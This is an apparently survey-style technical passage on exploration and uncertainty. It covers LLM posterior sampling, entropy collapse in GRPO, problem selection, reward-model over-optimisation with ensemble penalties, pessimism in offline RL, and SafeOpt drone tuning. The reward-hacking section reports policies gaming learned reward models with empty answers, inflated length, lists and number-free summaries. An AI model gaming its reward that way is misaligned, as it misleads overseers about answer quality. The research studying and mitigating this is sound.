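Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, leave the exploration strategy to an existing algorithm, PSRL, and use a language model only for its individual steps:

1. A written "posterior" describes what the agent knows about its environment and how uncertain it is.
2. Before each episode, one model reads this text and writes down a single specific hypothesis.
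3. A second model acts as if the hypothesis were true until the episode ends.
4. A third model updates the text with what happened.

One task was a combination lock with three different digits, which makes 720 possible codes. After entering each digit, the agent learns whether it is in the right place, belongs elsewhere in the code or isn't in it. If the agent enters 1-2-3 and learns that the 1 is in the right place, the 2 belongs elsewhere and the 3 isn't in the code, the code must be 1-?-2, with seven possible digits in the middle. The first model picks one of these codes, say 1-7-2, and the second enters it.

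This explores well without any instruction to explore, because every new hypothesis must fit the results so far. It isn't the fastest method, though. Testing the seven codes one by one takes four more attempts on average. Entering 4-5-6 can't open the lock, but it tests three digits at once, and choosing later guesses in the same way lowers the average to about 2.6. Posterior sampling never enters a code that can't open the lock, for the reason Russo and Van Roy gave.

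The method still beat three other designs for language-model agents on the lock and on a version of the word game Wordle. In Wordle, the best of those designs was not significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o, even when it used a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

On the five-button problem, the results depended on the temperature of the model that writes the hypotheses. Suppose a button has paid out on 3 of 5 presses. With a uniform prior, the exact posterior for its payout rate has a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.17. If the model writes something close to 0.57 nearly every time, the agent becomes greedy. Arumugam and Griffiths saw greedy behaviour in many runs even at a temperature of 1. At 1.2, regret over 100 presses was lower than for ordinary Thompson sampling, but this isn't strong evidence of an advantage, because there were only 20 runs and the temperature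 was picked from four.

A different weakness appeared in a customer-service task, where the agent had 20 turns to ask questions or propose fixes for a technical problem. GPT-4o wrote the initial list of possible causes with their probabilities, but the list sometimes omitted the true cause, and the algorithm has no step for adding it. When the researchers made sure the list included the true cause, without marking it as the answer, the agent did far better than the other designs.

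The method also struggled when actions had random effects. In RiverSwim, a swimmer can drift downstream for a reward of 0.005 or swim upstream for a reward of 1, but each upstream stroke succeeds only 35% of the time. GPT-4o couldn't keep its written record accurate, even with the river cut to three positions. A stronger model, o1-mini, did about as well there as ordinary PSRL, but its planning failed on a longer river. Ordinary PSRL is therefore still the safer choice for small problems that fit in a table. The written version is useful mainly when the posterior is hard to express in numbers.

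### Why training on mathematics narrows the answers

Exploration also matters when a language model learns to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model writes several solutions, and a program checks the final answers. In GRPO, a common training method, each solution gets the score

$$\hat A=\frac{r-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 2 of 8 solutions are correct, they score 1.73 each and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

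The *entropy* of the model's output measures how varied its solutions are, and this kind of training tends to lower it. Suppose the model solves a type of problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, both correct, and gets it wrong the other 30%. If a softmax turns adjustable scores into these probabilities, the average push on the score of method $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,(r_y-\bar r)$$

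where $\pi(y)$ is its probability and $\bar r$ is the average reward, here 0.7. The push is 0.18 for A, 0.03 for B and −0.21 for the wrong answers. A gains six times as much as B simply because the model already uses it more. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, B has fallen to about 3%, although it was always correct, and entropy has dropped from 0.90 to 0.19 nats.

This becomes a problem when only B works. If the model tries B 10% of the time, eight attempts have a 57% chance of including it at least once. At 3%, the chance falls to 22%, so the model more often gets no correct solution to learn from.

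Training can raise *pass@1*, the chance that one attempt is correct, while lowering *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem solved with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 20% of the time, and training changes this to 100% for one and 0% for the other. Average pass@1 rises from 20% to 50%, while average pass@16 falls from 97% to 50%. The trained model is better for a user who wants one answer, but worse at finding solutions that further training could use.

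Training for success can also reduce exploration outside mathematics. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much of an interactive environment a model discovers when its only task is to explore. For Qwen3-4B, GRPO training on tasks lowered the share discovered from 28.5% to 18.8%.

### Bonuses for new solutions

A model's output can have high entropy even when the model has little left to learn, as with the request for a cat's name. A model may also write the same wrong proof every time, with low entropy, because its training never included the right method. A bonus for entropy rewards varied phrasing as well as new ideas, while a bonus for novelty requires a rule for which solutions count as new.

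Counting how often each method appears, instead of each text, would address this. If method A has appeared 600 times and method B 100 times, a bonus of $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the count, is 0.04 for A and 0.10 for B, which helps to keep B in use. But far more methods are wrong than right, so a large bonus would reward new mistakes. Giving the bonus only to correct solutions avoids this, but doesn't help on problems the model has never solved.

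*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) rewards longer reasoning and cites the theory of count-based bonuses and UCB's logarithmic regret in support. The regret guarantee applies to a few options that the learner can try repeatedly. Long solutions almost never repeat word for word, and length alone doesn't show whether a model has tried a new idea. The guarantee therefore doesn't establish that rewarding length would raise pass@1 or pass@k.

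### Choosing which problems to train on

The trainer can also choose the problems. *Learn More with Less* (Yi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) began with ordinary active learning, picking 10% of the MATH dataset of mathematics problems for a small Qwen model. Picking problems by uncertainty, by varied features or by asking a language model gave about the same accuracy as picking them at random.

*Perplexity* measures the model's uncertainty about a solution. It is 1 divided by the typical probability the model gives each word, so a probability of 0.9 gives a perplexity of 1.1, and 0.3 gives 3.3. Correct solutions with high perplexity caused very large updates, because training pushes up all those low probabilities at once, and this made learning unstable.

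Yi and colleagues therefore prefer problems on which the model's confidence agrees with the checked results. From many solutions to each problem, they calculate

$$r_{pb}=\frac{\bar U_1-\bar U_0}{s}\sqrt{\frac{K_0K_1}{K^2}}$$

Here $\bar U_1$ and $\bar U_0$ are the average perplexities of the $K_1$ correct and $K_0$ wrong solutions, and $s$ is the standard deviation over all $K$. A lower score is better. If four correct solutions each have a perplexity of 1.2 and four wrong ones each have 1.6, the score is −1, the best possible. Swapping the perplexities gives +1.

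This version selects the problems before training. A second version works during training and keeps 30% of each batch. It uses a related score that is high when correct solutions have low perplexity and wrong ones have high perplexity. The table shows the second version's accuracy in percent with a single attempt. GSM8K is an easier set of school problems.

| Problems used in each batch | Qwen 7B, MATH | Qwen 3B, MATH | Llama 8B, MATH | Llama 8B, GSM8K |
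|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73.2 | 63.8 | 52.0 | 90.2 |
| Random 30% | 68.2 | 58.8 | 50.6 | 88.0 |
| Highest perplexity | 72.1 | 62.5 | 51.6 | 90.5 |
| Highest entropy | 71.8 | 62.8 | 51.3 | 88.7 |
| Best agreement | 72.9 | 64.0 | 52.5 | 89.9 |

Selecting by agreement came within 0.5 points of training on every problem. Selecting by uncertainty alone usually did slightly worse, although perplexity beat agreement on GSM8K with Llama. Selecting by uncertainty also clearly beat random selection here, but not when Yi and colleagues chose the problems in advance. In that setting, agreement scored 72.1 on MATH with the larger Qwen model, perplexity 71.0 and random selection 70.8. Picking the problems that the model most often got wrong scored only 68.3. Unlearnable questions about photographs had wasted labels in a similar way.

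The saving during training comes from fewer updates to the model. The 30% figure doesn't mean 70% fewer answers to check, because both versions need the correct answer to every candidate problem before they can score it, and the model must write solutions to all of them. A method that needs fewer reference answers would have to choose problems without seeing those answers, which is possible with perplexity and entropy.

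Entropy fell quickly when the model trained on every problem, but stayed higher early in training with selection by agreement. Yi and colleagues take this as a sign of better exploration. But they report only pass@1, so it isn't known whether the selected problems also helped the model keep rarer solutions.

### A model's own uncertainty as a guide

A language model can express uncertainty through the probabilities of its words, the variation among repeated answers, or a stated probability. Word probabilities are the easiest to get but the least suitable for exploration, because they also reflect the choice of phrasing. Gurjar and colleagues acknowledge that the average they use isn't an exact measure of epistemic uncertainty.

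Repeated answers and stated probabilities come closer to a posterior, but in the posterior-sampling experiments the sampled hypotheses varied too little and the stated probabilities sometimes left out the true cause.

A model with better beliefs doesn't automatically ask better questions. Guiomar and colleagues used the evidence available at each point to calculate the exact probability that the button GPT-5 chose was the odd one. After 15 presses with extended reasoning, this probability was 80% for its final guess but only 61% for the button it was pressing to gather evidence. In this game, the best button to press is also the one most likely to be odd, so GPT-5 wasn't fully using what it could work out when it chose which button to press.

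A language model's own uncertainty is therefore not yet reliable enough to guide exploration without outside counts, a calculator or occasional random choices. It is safer to use for choosing test questions, because importance weighting can correct for how the questions were selected. An exploring agent has no such correction for an option it never tries.

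## Holding back where a learned reward is uncertain

An uncertain score is a reason to ask for a label while a program is choosing answers to compare, but it is a reason for caution once labelling has stopped and a language model is training against the finished reward model. The language model can learn to write answers that the reward model scores too highly, like the empty answers that won more than 70% of comparisons in one of the experiments above. Researchers call it *reward hacking* or *reward over-optimisation* when the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

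### A true score that rises and then falls

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know how good the answers really are, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller models.

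They did this by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. For best-of-n, the true score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised and the original answers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

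The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is about $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. So if the true score peaks when choosing the best of 20 answers, choosing the best of about 10,000 gives a result no better than an ordinary answer.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more labels led to higher true scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount, although they tried only two sizes. Adding a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, had much the same effect as stopping early, but they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

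*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a similar design, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth and reward models of up to 4 billion parameters. A formula based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, fitted the results well for $M$ from 600 to 300,000. This function grows very slowly, so each further improvement takes many more labels than the last.

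### Why optimisation finds the errors

Part of the problem is the winner's curse, because picking the highest score also selects for answers that the reward model overrates. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of any rise in the score reflects better quality. Quality would still improve as the score rose, so Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of error can't explain why the true score falls.

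Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the training data. Suppose people compared answers of 50 to 200 words and usually preferred the longer one. The reward model may learn that longer answers are always better, which is a good rule within that range. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards 1,000-word answers, though nobody has checked the rule at that length. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

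### The same error bar, subtracted

Optimism adds the width of the error bar to an estimate, and pessimism subtracts it. Suppose three reward models score three answers. All three give answer A a 7, but they give answer B 9, 9 and 3. They all give answer C 9.5 because they have learned to favour long answers and C is very long.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Minimum | 7 | 3 | 9.5 |
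| Mean minus half the variance | 7 | 3 | 9.5 |
| Mean plus half the variance (optimism) | 7 | 11 | 9.5 |

The mean doesn't distinguish A from B. Both pessimistic rules rank A above B, because one of the three models may have detected a real fault in B. The optimistic rule ranks B highest, which makes sense if the next step is to ask a person about it. But both pessimistic rules rank C above A and B, because the models agree on C and so it receives no penalty.

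Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these rules from one formula. An imaginary adversary may replace the distribution of scores with a worse one, but pays a cost that grows with the size of the change. The resulting reward is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the cost. Reversing both minus signs gives the optimistic version. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the two versions are exactly $\mu-\sigma^2/2\beta$ and $\mu+\sigma^2/2\beta$.

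A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ close to 0 gives the minimum. Answer B gets 6.6 with $\beta=10$ and 4.1 with $\beta=1$. The simpler formula for normal distributions can give a reward that is much too low. With $\beta=0.5$ it gives B a reward of −1, although no model scored it below 3.

The paper contains no experiments, and Hahami and colleagues point out that the formula helps only if the variance reflects real epistemic uncertainty. A small ensemble also estimates variance poorly. With five members, the estimate is typically off by about 71% of the true variance.

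### What ensembles prevented

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty in a setup like Gao and colleagues'. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. Each ensemble had five smaller models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some tests the researchers reversed 25% of the labels, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate.

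Best-of-n sampling used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Optimising the ensemble's minimum score, or its mean score with a variance penalty, showed no over-optimisation even with noisy labels, whereas optimising the mean alone did over-optimise with noisy labels. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

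Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two pessimistic rules reduced it, but they needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

With noisy labels, the ensemble's disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. The larger growth showed that the policy was moving towards answers like B without the penalty.

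### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from different random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were writing helpful replies, summarising Reddit posts and writing factually accurate summaries.

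The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they disagreed about which answers were best. On the first two tasks, two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Optimising a policy against one of the models increased their disagreement.

Ensembles therefore worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. For the Reddit summaries, best-of-n with the largest such ensemble beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model. Taking the mean of the members' scores usually worked as well, or nearly as well, as the more cautious rules.

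A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, they found more over-optimisation after reinforcement learning.

Even the best ensembles allowed obvious reward hacking. About 8% of the helpful replies in the preference data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly 50% of replies were. The Reddit summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy instead produced short summaries that left out numbers, since a summary with few claims has few chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every member of an ensemble can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. They expect dropout and epistemic neural networks to have the same weakness.

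The source of the labels may explain part of the difference between the two studies. In Coste and colleagues' setup, a reward model served as the ground truth. If that model also overrated long answers, the same bias in the ensemble would not have counted as an error.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. C's scores of 9.5 are equally consistent with a true quality of 9.5 and no error, or a true quality of 5 that all three models overrate by 4.5. The scores and the disagreement are the same either way, so only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases.

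Shared errors also limit what a larger ensemble can add. If $J$ reward models are equally noisy and their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is only as reliable as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. In an audit with four models, Afrin and Shihab measured about 1.5. In the equal-noise formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

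They also compared ways of combining five models to pick the best of 32 solutions to school mathematics problems. Using the mean picked a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, and using the minimum or an uncertainty penalty did so for 10.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ensemble did slightly better than a single model and overestimated the quality of its choices less. Differences were hard to detect in this test because only 3% of the solutions were correct.

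Outside evidence can also require a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a statistical guarantee that uses two external measures of quality, but with 80 pairs of solutions it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that it would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Penalties in recent training methods

Full ensembles of large reward models take a lot of memory and computation, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to avoid. Later work has looked for other sources of uncertainty and other places to apply the penalty.

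*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives uncertain rewards less weight in GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. One mistaken reward can therefore distort the scores of the other answers. Suppose four answers get rewards of 5, 5, 6 and 12, and the 12 is a mistake. GRPO turns these into −0.69, −0.69, −0.34 and 1.72, so training discourages the answer with a 6, although it has the highest of the three reliable rewards. Without the 12, that answer would have scored +1.41.

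*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts a reward both when the reward model is uncertain and when human preferences are inconsistent. This inconsistency is partly aleatoric, so the penalty covers more than epistemic uncertainty. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) takes its uncertainty estimates from ensembles or prompted language models. For direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over several implicit rewards.

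If the uncertainty estimate comes from models that agree, none of these penalties can be relied on to catch answer C, but a penalty for distance from familiar answers can catch it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares each answer's features with those of answers from the model before reinforcement learning. If ordinary answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, a 400-word answer is four standard deviations away and gets a penalty, however high its reward score. But an excellent answer that is just as unusual gets the same penalty.

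Some methods try to limit this drawback. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes GARDO, a method for image generators. GARDO penalizes only samples on which the reward model is very uncertain, and it updates the reference model as training progresses.

Pessimism can also help without further training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that ordinary best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when $n$ is large, and presents a pessimistic method whose performance doesn't fall as $n$ grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that staying close to the original model's answers can rule out better ones that are only slightly unusual, so it instead lowers the scores of individual answers whose rewards are uncertain. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell with ordinary best-of-n as $n$ grew, but kept rising with this method.

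### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning has a form of the same problem. The agent learns from a log of past actions and can't try new ones, so it can't correct its overestimates. Suppose the delivery robot's log contains many left turns, worth 5, and a few right turns that seem to be worth 9.

*MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from every predicted reward. Its main steps are:

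1. Train an ensemble of models on the log to predict the next state.
2. Use the models to simulate short sequences of actions, starting from states in the log.
3. Replace each reward $r$ with $r-\lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ is the estimated error of the models and $\lambda$ is a constant.
4. Train the policy on the simulated experience.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls such penalties "negative bonuses" because they are exploration bonuses with the sign reversed. If $u$ is 3 for the right turn and 0 for the left, the robot still turns right with $\lambda=1$ (6 against 5) but turns left with $\lambda=2$ (3 against 5).

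*MOPO* proves that the learned policy will do about as well as any policy that stays where $u$ is small. The proof requires $u$ to be an upper bound on the model's real error. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that in practice researchers replace this bound with a rule of thumb based on the ensemble.

*MOReL* (2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. It labels each combination of state and action as known or unknown. An unknown combination gives a reward of $-\kappa$ and sends the simulated agent to a state called HALT, which it can never leave. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the practical version counts a combination as unknown if any two models in the ensemble disagree about the next state by more than a threshold. If the disagreement about the right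 turn is over the threshold, the robot avoids the turn even if its estimated value is 90.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) needs neither a model of the environment nor an ensemble. It adds a term to the training of the value function that lowers the values of actions the policy wants to take and raises the values of actions in the log. When the values are stored in a table, each update gives

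$$Q(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where $\hat Q$ is the ordinary estimate, $\pi$ is the policy's probability of taking the action, $\pi_{\text{log}}$ is the action's share of the log, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 90% of the logged turns are left, the policy currently takes each turn half the time, and $\alpha=1$. The value of turning left rises from 5 to 5.4, and that of turning right falls from 9 to 5. The next update therefore moves the policy towards turning left.

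Under mild conditions, the resulting estimate of the policy's value is no higher than its true value. But the penalty doesn't really measure uncertainty. If $\alpha$ and the 90% share of left turns stayed the same, a log ten times as long would give exactly the same penalty, even though it would contain much more evidence about turning right.

### How well the penalties track real errors

The usual MOPO penalty is the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such penalties as epistemic, but a predicted standard deviation can also include randomness in the environment. The robot may then avoid a slippery corridor even when it has plenty of data on it.

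*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several ensemble penalties with the models' real errors. The penalties were better at identifying wrong predictions than situations far from the logged data. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the models sometimes predicted unfamiliar situations correctly, and a penalty for distance alone would have discouraged the agent from using those predictions.

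Even a good error estimate has to be weighted correctly. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, using a log from an expert policy. When $\lambda$, the weight on the error estimate, was 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the learned model's simulations but made little progress when tested outside it. With $\lambda=1$, the simulated rewards agreed much better with the test results. Finding this out required those tests, which someone who has only a log may not be able to run.

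Too much caution can also hurt performance. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the log contains expert behaviour. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), conservative Q-learning did worse on two simulated walking and running tasks as the share of random actions in the log increased. Its penalty favours common actions, which are often bad in such a log.

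### When caution prevents learning

Suppose the delivery robot goes back to work with a pessimistic policy and keeps learning. It turns left every time, so it collects no data on the right corridor, and the error bar that led it to avoid that corridor never shrinks. If the right corridor is actually worth 9, the robot loses 4 points on every trip.

Pessimism therefore suits a fixed dataset, where no new data will arrive, and a deployed system, where users bear the consequences of a bad guess. Optimism suits data collection if a bad trial does no serious harm. This condition is harder to meet with a physical machine than with a chatbot in a laboratory.

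A language model's developers can use both. They can send answer B to a person because the reward models disagree about it, and withhold a high reward until the label arrives. Gao and colleagues estimated what fresh labels are worth in reinforcement learning. If developers retrain the reward model at $k$ evenly spaced points while the policy moves a total distance $d$, the final true score rises by about

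$$\beta\,d\,\ln k$$

where $\beta$ is now the constant for reinforcement learning. The gain is largest where over-optimisation is worst, because $\beta$ is also the constant that pulls the true score down. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same after each retraining, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

Neither optimism nor pessimism would select answer C for checking, because its error bar has zero width. Developers are more likely to find this kind of error if they also have people judge a random sample of the policy's current answers, including ones that every reward model scores highly.

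## Tuning a flying robot without crashing it

A program can judge a drone's controller settings only by flying with them, and a bad setting may destroy the drone. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tackled this problem on a real quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They used SafeOpt, an algorithm that uses the lower end of a setting's error bar to determine whether the drone may try it, and the width of the error bars to choose which setting to try next.

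### Thirty flights

The drone was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 with built-in control software that the researchers could not model accurately. On top of it they ran a simple controller that told the drone how far to tilt:

$$u=k_1(x-r)+k_2v$$

Here $x$ is the drone's position, $r$ its target and $v$ its velocity. The program had to choose $k_1$, which sets how hard the drone heads for the target, and $k_2$, which damps the movement. There were 10,000 combinations, with each number between −0.6 and 0.1. The researchers deliberately included positive values, which certainly lead to crashes.

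Each test flight lasted five seconds, and the drone had to move one metre sideways. Its score fell with its distance from the target, its speed, its tilt and the control effort. The researchers tied the performance floor to 95% of the first controller's score, to rule out settings that flew significantly worse. (Scores are negative costs, so the printed formula puts the floor slightly above the first controller's own score. The accompanying explanation makes sense only if the floor is slightly below it.)

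The program started from $k_1=k_2=-0.4$, which was stable but performed poorly. In 30 flights it found settings that gave a fast, smooth response, and no flight scored below the floor. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with 0.1 for both numbers, where the uncertainty was largest, and made the drone unstable.

### How SafeOpt picks the next flight

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed SafeOpt and tested it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation for patients with spinal injuries. The version on the drone repeats these steps:

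1. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores so far, which gives every setting an estimate $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Calculate a lower bound $\mu-\beta\sigma$ and an upper bound $\mu+\beta\sigma$. Berkenkamp and colleagues used $\beta=2$.
3. Classify a setting as safe if its lower bound is at or above the floor.
4. Find the possible *maximisers*, the safe settings whose upper bound reaches the highest lower bound.
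5. Find the possible *expanders*, the safe settings where a score at the upper bound would make at least one more setting safe.
6. From these two groups, fly the setting with the widest error bar.

Suppose the floor is 0 and there are four settings:

| Setting | Error bar | Safe | Possible maximiser | Possible expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 to 6 | yes | yes | no |
| B | 3.5 to 5 | yes | yes | no |
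| C | 0.3 to 3.7 | yes | no | yes |
| D | −2 to 14 | no | – | – |

An optimistic algorithm would choose D, which might crash the drone. SafeOpt chooses C, which can't be the best setting, but testing it might show that its neighbours are safe.

### The guarantee

The original algorithm also uses a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, a limit on how fast the score can change between settings. Any setting within distance $d$ of one with lower bound $\ell$ is safe if $\ell-Ld$ is at or above the floor.

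Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt never tests a setting below the floor and eventually finds one within $\varepsilon$ of the best it can safely reach. The proof assumes that:

- the user knows at least one safe setting at the start
- the number of settings is finite
- the score never changes faster than $L$, and the user knows $L$
- the measurement noise has a known limit and averages zero
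- the user knows an upper bound $B$ on the complexity of the score function
- the program calculates $\beta$ from $B$, $\delta$ and the amount of information the measurements can provide.

The best setting SafeOpt can safely reach may not be the best overall. If a band of dangerous settings separates two safe regions, SafeOpt stays in the region where it started. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids this problem, but only by assuming more about the starting set.

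### The bound that nobody knows

In the proof, complexity means the function's *norm* in a space of functions that the kernel defines. The norm grows with the size of the function and with how abruptly it changes. With a kernel that equals 1 at zero distance, a single smooth bump of height 10 has a norm of 10. A function that drops from 1 to −1 between two settings with a kernel value of 0.98 also has a norm of at least 10, although its values there are small. To bound the norm, an engineer therefore has to rule out sharp drops between untested settings.

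The formula for $\beta$ also produces extremely wide error bars. In the original paper it is equivalent to

$$\beta=\sqrt{2B+300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta)}$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could provide (here $B$ bounds the square of the norm). With $\gamma_t=1$ and $\delta=1\%$, $\beta$ would be at least 390 by the 30th flight. With error bars that wide, the drone could hardly have tried anything new.

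Engineers have therefore guessed, usually setting $\beta$ to 2, 3 or 4. A follow-up paper, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), acknowledges that a constant $\beta$ roughly limits the risk of each flight, not of the whole series. With $\beta=2$, a setting exactly at the edge of the safe set has a 2.3% chance of being below the floor, even if the Gaussian process is right. Thirty such flights with independent errors would have a 50% chance of at least one violation. Real sessions are less risky because most flights are not at the edge.

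### How often the guess fails

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured how often this leads to violations. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function, allowing 20 evaluations per run. They gave the algorithms the correct kernel and a valid Lipschitz constant, so the main possible source of error was the width of the error bars.

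The table's last column shows where the value of the final choice falls between the floor (0%) and the function's maximum (100%). Fiedler and colleagues used a newer formula for $\beta$ in the rows that give a value of $B$.

| Version | Runs that couldn't start | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta=2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
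| SafeOpt, $B=2.5$ (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, $B=10$ (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, $B=20$ (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The usual guess of $\beta=2$ led to a violation in about 4% of runs on average, but in more than 25% on the worst function. A user can't tell beforehand which kind of function they have. One drone session without a violation is also weak evidence that $\beta=2$ is safe, since 96% of sessions would have no violation even if the failure rate were 4%.

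The correct bound $B$ prevented violations, but it made $\beta$ greater than 10, which stopped 30% of runs from starting. Doubling $B$ stopped 68%, so an engineer can't pick a very large $B$ just to be careful.

A wrong length scale also caused violations. Fiedler and colleagues report that when the model's length scale was four times too long, violations occurred in 12.57% of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) on the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the average across functions can't be higher than the rate on the worst one.

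### Relying on the slope alone

LoSBO, their alternative, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. If a flight gets a score of $y$, the program treats another setting at distance $d$ as safe only if

$$y-E-Ld\ge h$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error and $h$ is the floor. With $y=6$, $E=1$, $L=10$ and $h=0$, every setting within 0.5 is safe. The Gaussian process only chooses among the safe settings, so a bad guess for $\beta$ can waste flights but can't cause a violation.

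Safety now depends on having the right values for $L$ and $E$. If the true slope can reach 15, a setting 0.5 away might score as low as −2.5. Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the test functions and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real drone. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), a summary for control engineers, that a limit on the slope at least has a physical meaning and can come from physics or a detailed simulation. They know of no way to get a bound on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge.

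They also describe a version that doesn't need a grid of settings. With 100 values per setting, two settings give 10,000 combinations, but six give a trillion.

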